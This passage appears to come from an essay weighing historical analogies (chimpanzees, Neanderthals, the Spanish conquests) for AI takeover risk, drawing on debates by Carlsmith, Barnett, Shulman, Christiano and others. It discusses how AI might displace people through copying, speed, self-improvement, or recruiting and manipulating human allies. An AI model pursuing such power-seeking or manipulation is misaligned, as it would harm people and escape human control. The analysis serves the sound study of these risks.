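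The thought experiment also depends on modern institutions. The revived Neanderthals live among laws, courts and markets, and would lose a great deal if these collapsed. Nobody had such institutions 45,000 years ago, so the real Neanderthals' disappearance can't show whether modern institutions would protect us.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* makes a similar argument about law. If AIs had legal rights, they could get jobs and trade their work for property, even if they did not share human values. Both sides could gain, because specialisation and larger markets increase total output. Barnett accepts that AIs may become smarter than people, and compares them to genetically engineered humans who eventually surpass everyone else.

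Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, which economists call comparative advantage. But trade doesn't guarantee anyone enough to live on. Suppose a person needs food that costs $10 a day, and an AI can do a day of that person's work for $4, so an employer would pay the person no more than about $4. People who owned land or shares in AI companies could live on that income, as long as the law continued to protect their property. In the 2008 debate, the researcher Carl Shulman warned that cheap digital workers could drive wages below what a person needs to survive.

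In 2024, a commenter on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) used Neanderthals to answer the argument that AIs would lose too much by using violence and would find trade more attractive. The commenter wrote that the same considerations applied to *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, peaceful trade would have avoided the risk of escalation, and no single person controlled all of *Homo sapiens*. Yet Neanderthals went extinct, the commenter argued, largely because of what *Homo sapiens* did.

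The commenter drew two parallels with AI, suggesting that AIs might compete with people for land and energy and that their population might be larger and grow faster. The commenter called the analogy imperfect and inconclusive, and offered it as one reason among several.

These parallels are better supported than the argument about violence. Several models reproduce the Neanderthals' disappearance without any fighting, through competition for food, unequal numbers or absorption into modern human populations. If one of them is right, the risks of violence didn't affect the outcome. The analogy with AI is then more worrying in one respect, because the ability to fight back doesn't protect a population that is slowly losing its food supply.

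In a reply in the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett thought it clearly true that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence when it lives alongside a more intelligent one, and that the Neanderthals' fate supported this. He rejected the further claim that this happens by default, which he considered a popular view among effective altruists. On that view, the more intelligent population will generally develop goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share the same values.

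This distinction is useful because one extinction can't establish what happens by default. But Barnett also wrote that the evidence for lower Neanderthal intelligence was rather weak. If Neanderthals were not less intelligent, they don't illustrate even the first claim, and their disappearance would show only that one human population can replace another.

Barnett also suggested that people's best hope of long-term survival may be to merge with AIs, perhaps as Neanderthals merged with *Homo sapiens*. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because Neanderthal communities disappeared and only some of their DNA survived.

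### Which analogy fits which AI?

The two analogies support different conclusions about AI. The table also includes the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which participants in the reading group on Bostrom's book discussed in another session, *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014).

| Comparison | Difference in individual intelligence | Outcome | What it could support about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
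| People and chimpanzees | Large | People largely control whether chimpanzees survive | A far more intelligent AI could eventually control people's fate |
| Early modern humans and Neanderthals | Small or unproven | Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population | AIs could displace people without being more intelligent |
| Spanish and Aztecs or Incas | None | Spain conquered both empires | A small group could gain power quickly through technology, allies and luck |

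The chimpanzee comparison is relevant only to an AI far beyond human level. It doesn't show that the first AI to match people would dominate them, because such an AI would have no general advantage in intelligence. It also doesn't show that control would come quickly, since people gained their power over other apes only late in human history.

An AI at about human level is more like the *Homo sapiens* who moved into Neanderthal territory. If the two populations were equally intelligent, this analogy shows that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee survival, and that differences in numbers or organisation may be enough to decide the outcome. It can't support the conclusion that greater intelligence brings dominance. It also gives no reason to expect the first such AI to prevail, because Neanderthals may have reached human-level intelligence before *Homo sapiens*, and many early *Homo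 sapiens* groups left no descendants.

The choice of analogy matters partly because, as Carlsmith argues in his essay, classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little to lose by trying. If takeover is difficult, an AI has to weigh the chance of success against the consequences of failure. People's position relative to chimpanzees fits the classic assumption, but early modern humans had no such easy way to take over when they met Neanderthals.

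In the reading group, Joshua Fox cited the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive advantage, since a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that local rebels joined the Spanish, giving them far more than a few hundred fighters, and that European diseases killed many of their opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also recruit human allies, or manipulate one side in a war between humans. The conquests support his point that a small group need not do all the fighting itself, but they are not evidence about intelligence.

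Paul Christiano, another participant, thought a single project would need a very large advantage. The group had considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Christiano wrote that if the team's productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed that very fast changes could give one group a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

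### Copying

Machines also differ from every hominin in ways that might make both analogies misleading. For example, people can copy a program. Twenty doublings turn one copy into about a million. A human population that grew by 0.8% a year, the rate for Neanderthals under good conditions in Vaesen's model, would need about 1,700 years to grow by the same factor. The copies would still need chips and electricity, which would limit their number.

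If the Neanderthals disappeared because they were outnumbered, the most important similarity between AI and the threat they faced may be that AI can multiply easily by copying. Shulman argued in the 2008 debate that copies of one carefully chosen mind would also cooperate unusually well, because they would start with the same aims. Hanson doubted this and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight.

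Copying would also change how skills accumulate. In Henrich's equation, α is the loss in copying and β is the variation among learners. Exact digital copying makes α zero, so even one learner can preserve any skill. But if all the copies do the same thing, β is also zero, and a million copies discover no more than one. To benefit from their numbers, the copies would have to try different things and share what they learned.

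*Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals also couldn't enlarge their brains at will. *The Problem*, an essay that warns about superintelligent AI, notes that giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. That is easier than widening the human birth canal, which limits the size of a baby's head. *The Problem* therefore considers AI unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, a prediction that can't be tested against the hominin record.

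### Speed

Davis argued that running faster only saves time, because a slow machine can do everything a fast one can if people are willing to wait. MIRI replied that speed is dangerous because it saves time. A group of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months.

*Homo sapiens* existed for about 250,000 years before its lasting expansion across Eurasia. That delay would offer little reassurance about AI if an AI could go through a comparable period in a few months. But early humans spent those years finding food, raising children and learning from the results of their actions, as well as thinking. An AI would also have to wait for some things to happen in the world.

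If thinking takes a share *p* of the time needed for a project, and an AI thinks *s* times faster than a person, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking takes 90% of a project's time, a millionfold increase in thinking speed makes the project only about ten times faster, or about 100 times faster if thinking takes 99%. MIRI accepts that physical work could be a bottleneck, for example if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, and that such a bottleneck would make an AI easier to monitor.

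Rapid change from AI might also leave people with little say in decisions. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes this as a separate route to losing control, but also gives the counterarguments that AI may help people decide faster and that AI progress may not bring very rapid change.

### Self-modification

Hominins could improve their tools and teaching, but they couldn't redesign their own brains. A gene with a small advantage needed tens of thousands of years to spread. An AI might be able to improve its own program and then use its greater ability to find the next improvement.

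Yudkowsky compared such a process to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one other on average, and dies away if it causes fewer, so a small difference in the average can have a large effect if it crosses that threshold. In the Chicago reactor the average was 1.0006. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with that average is about 400 times stronger than at the start, whereas one with an average of 0.9994 has almost disappeared.

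By the same reasoning, a small difference in ability might have mattered greatly among hominins if it allowed early modern humans, but not Neanderthals, to keep improving their technology. But a threshold can also depend on how many people learn from one another, as in Henrich's model, so a rapid change doesn't show that the winning population was cleverer.

Self-improvement does not have to continue, either. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected researchers to make the easy improvements first and then find the remaining ones much harder. MIRI's reply to Davis leaves open whether early advances would set off faster ones or the process would repeatedly stall. Human culture is the closest thing to self-improvement in the hominin record, and it both sped up and stalled. Better tools could support more people, who could then develop better tools, but some groups also lost skills.

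This disagreement continued after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Critics complained that the book relied on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The same complaint applies to reassuring stories about revived Neanderthals. No hominin could copy itself exactly, think a million times faster than its neighbours or rewrite its own mind, so researchers can only learn how much these abilities matter by studying AI systems.
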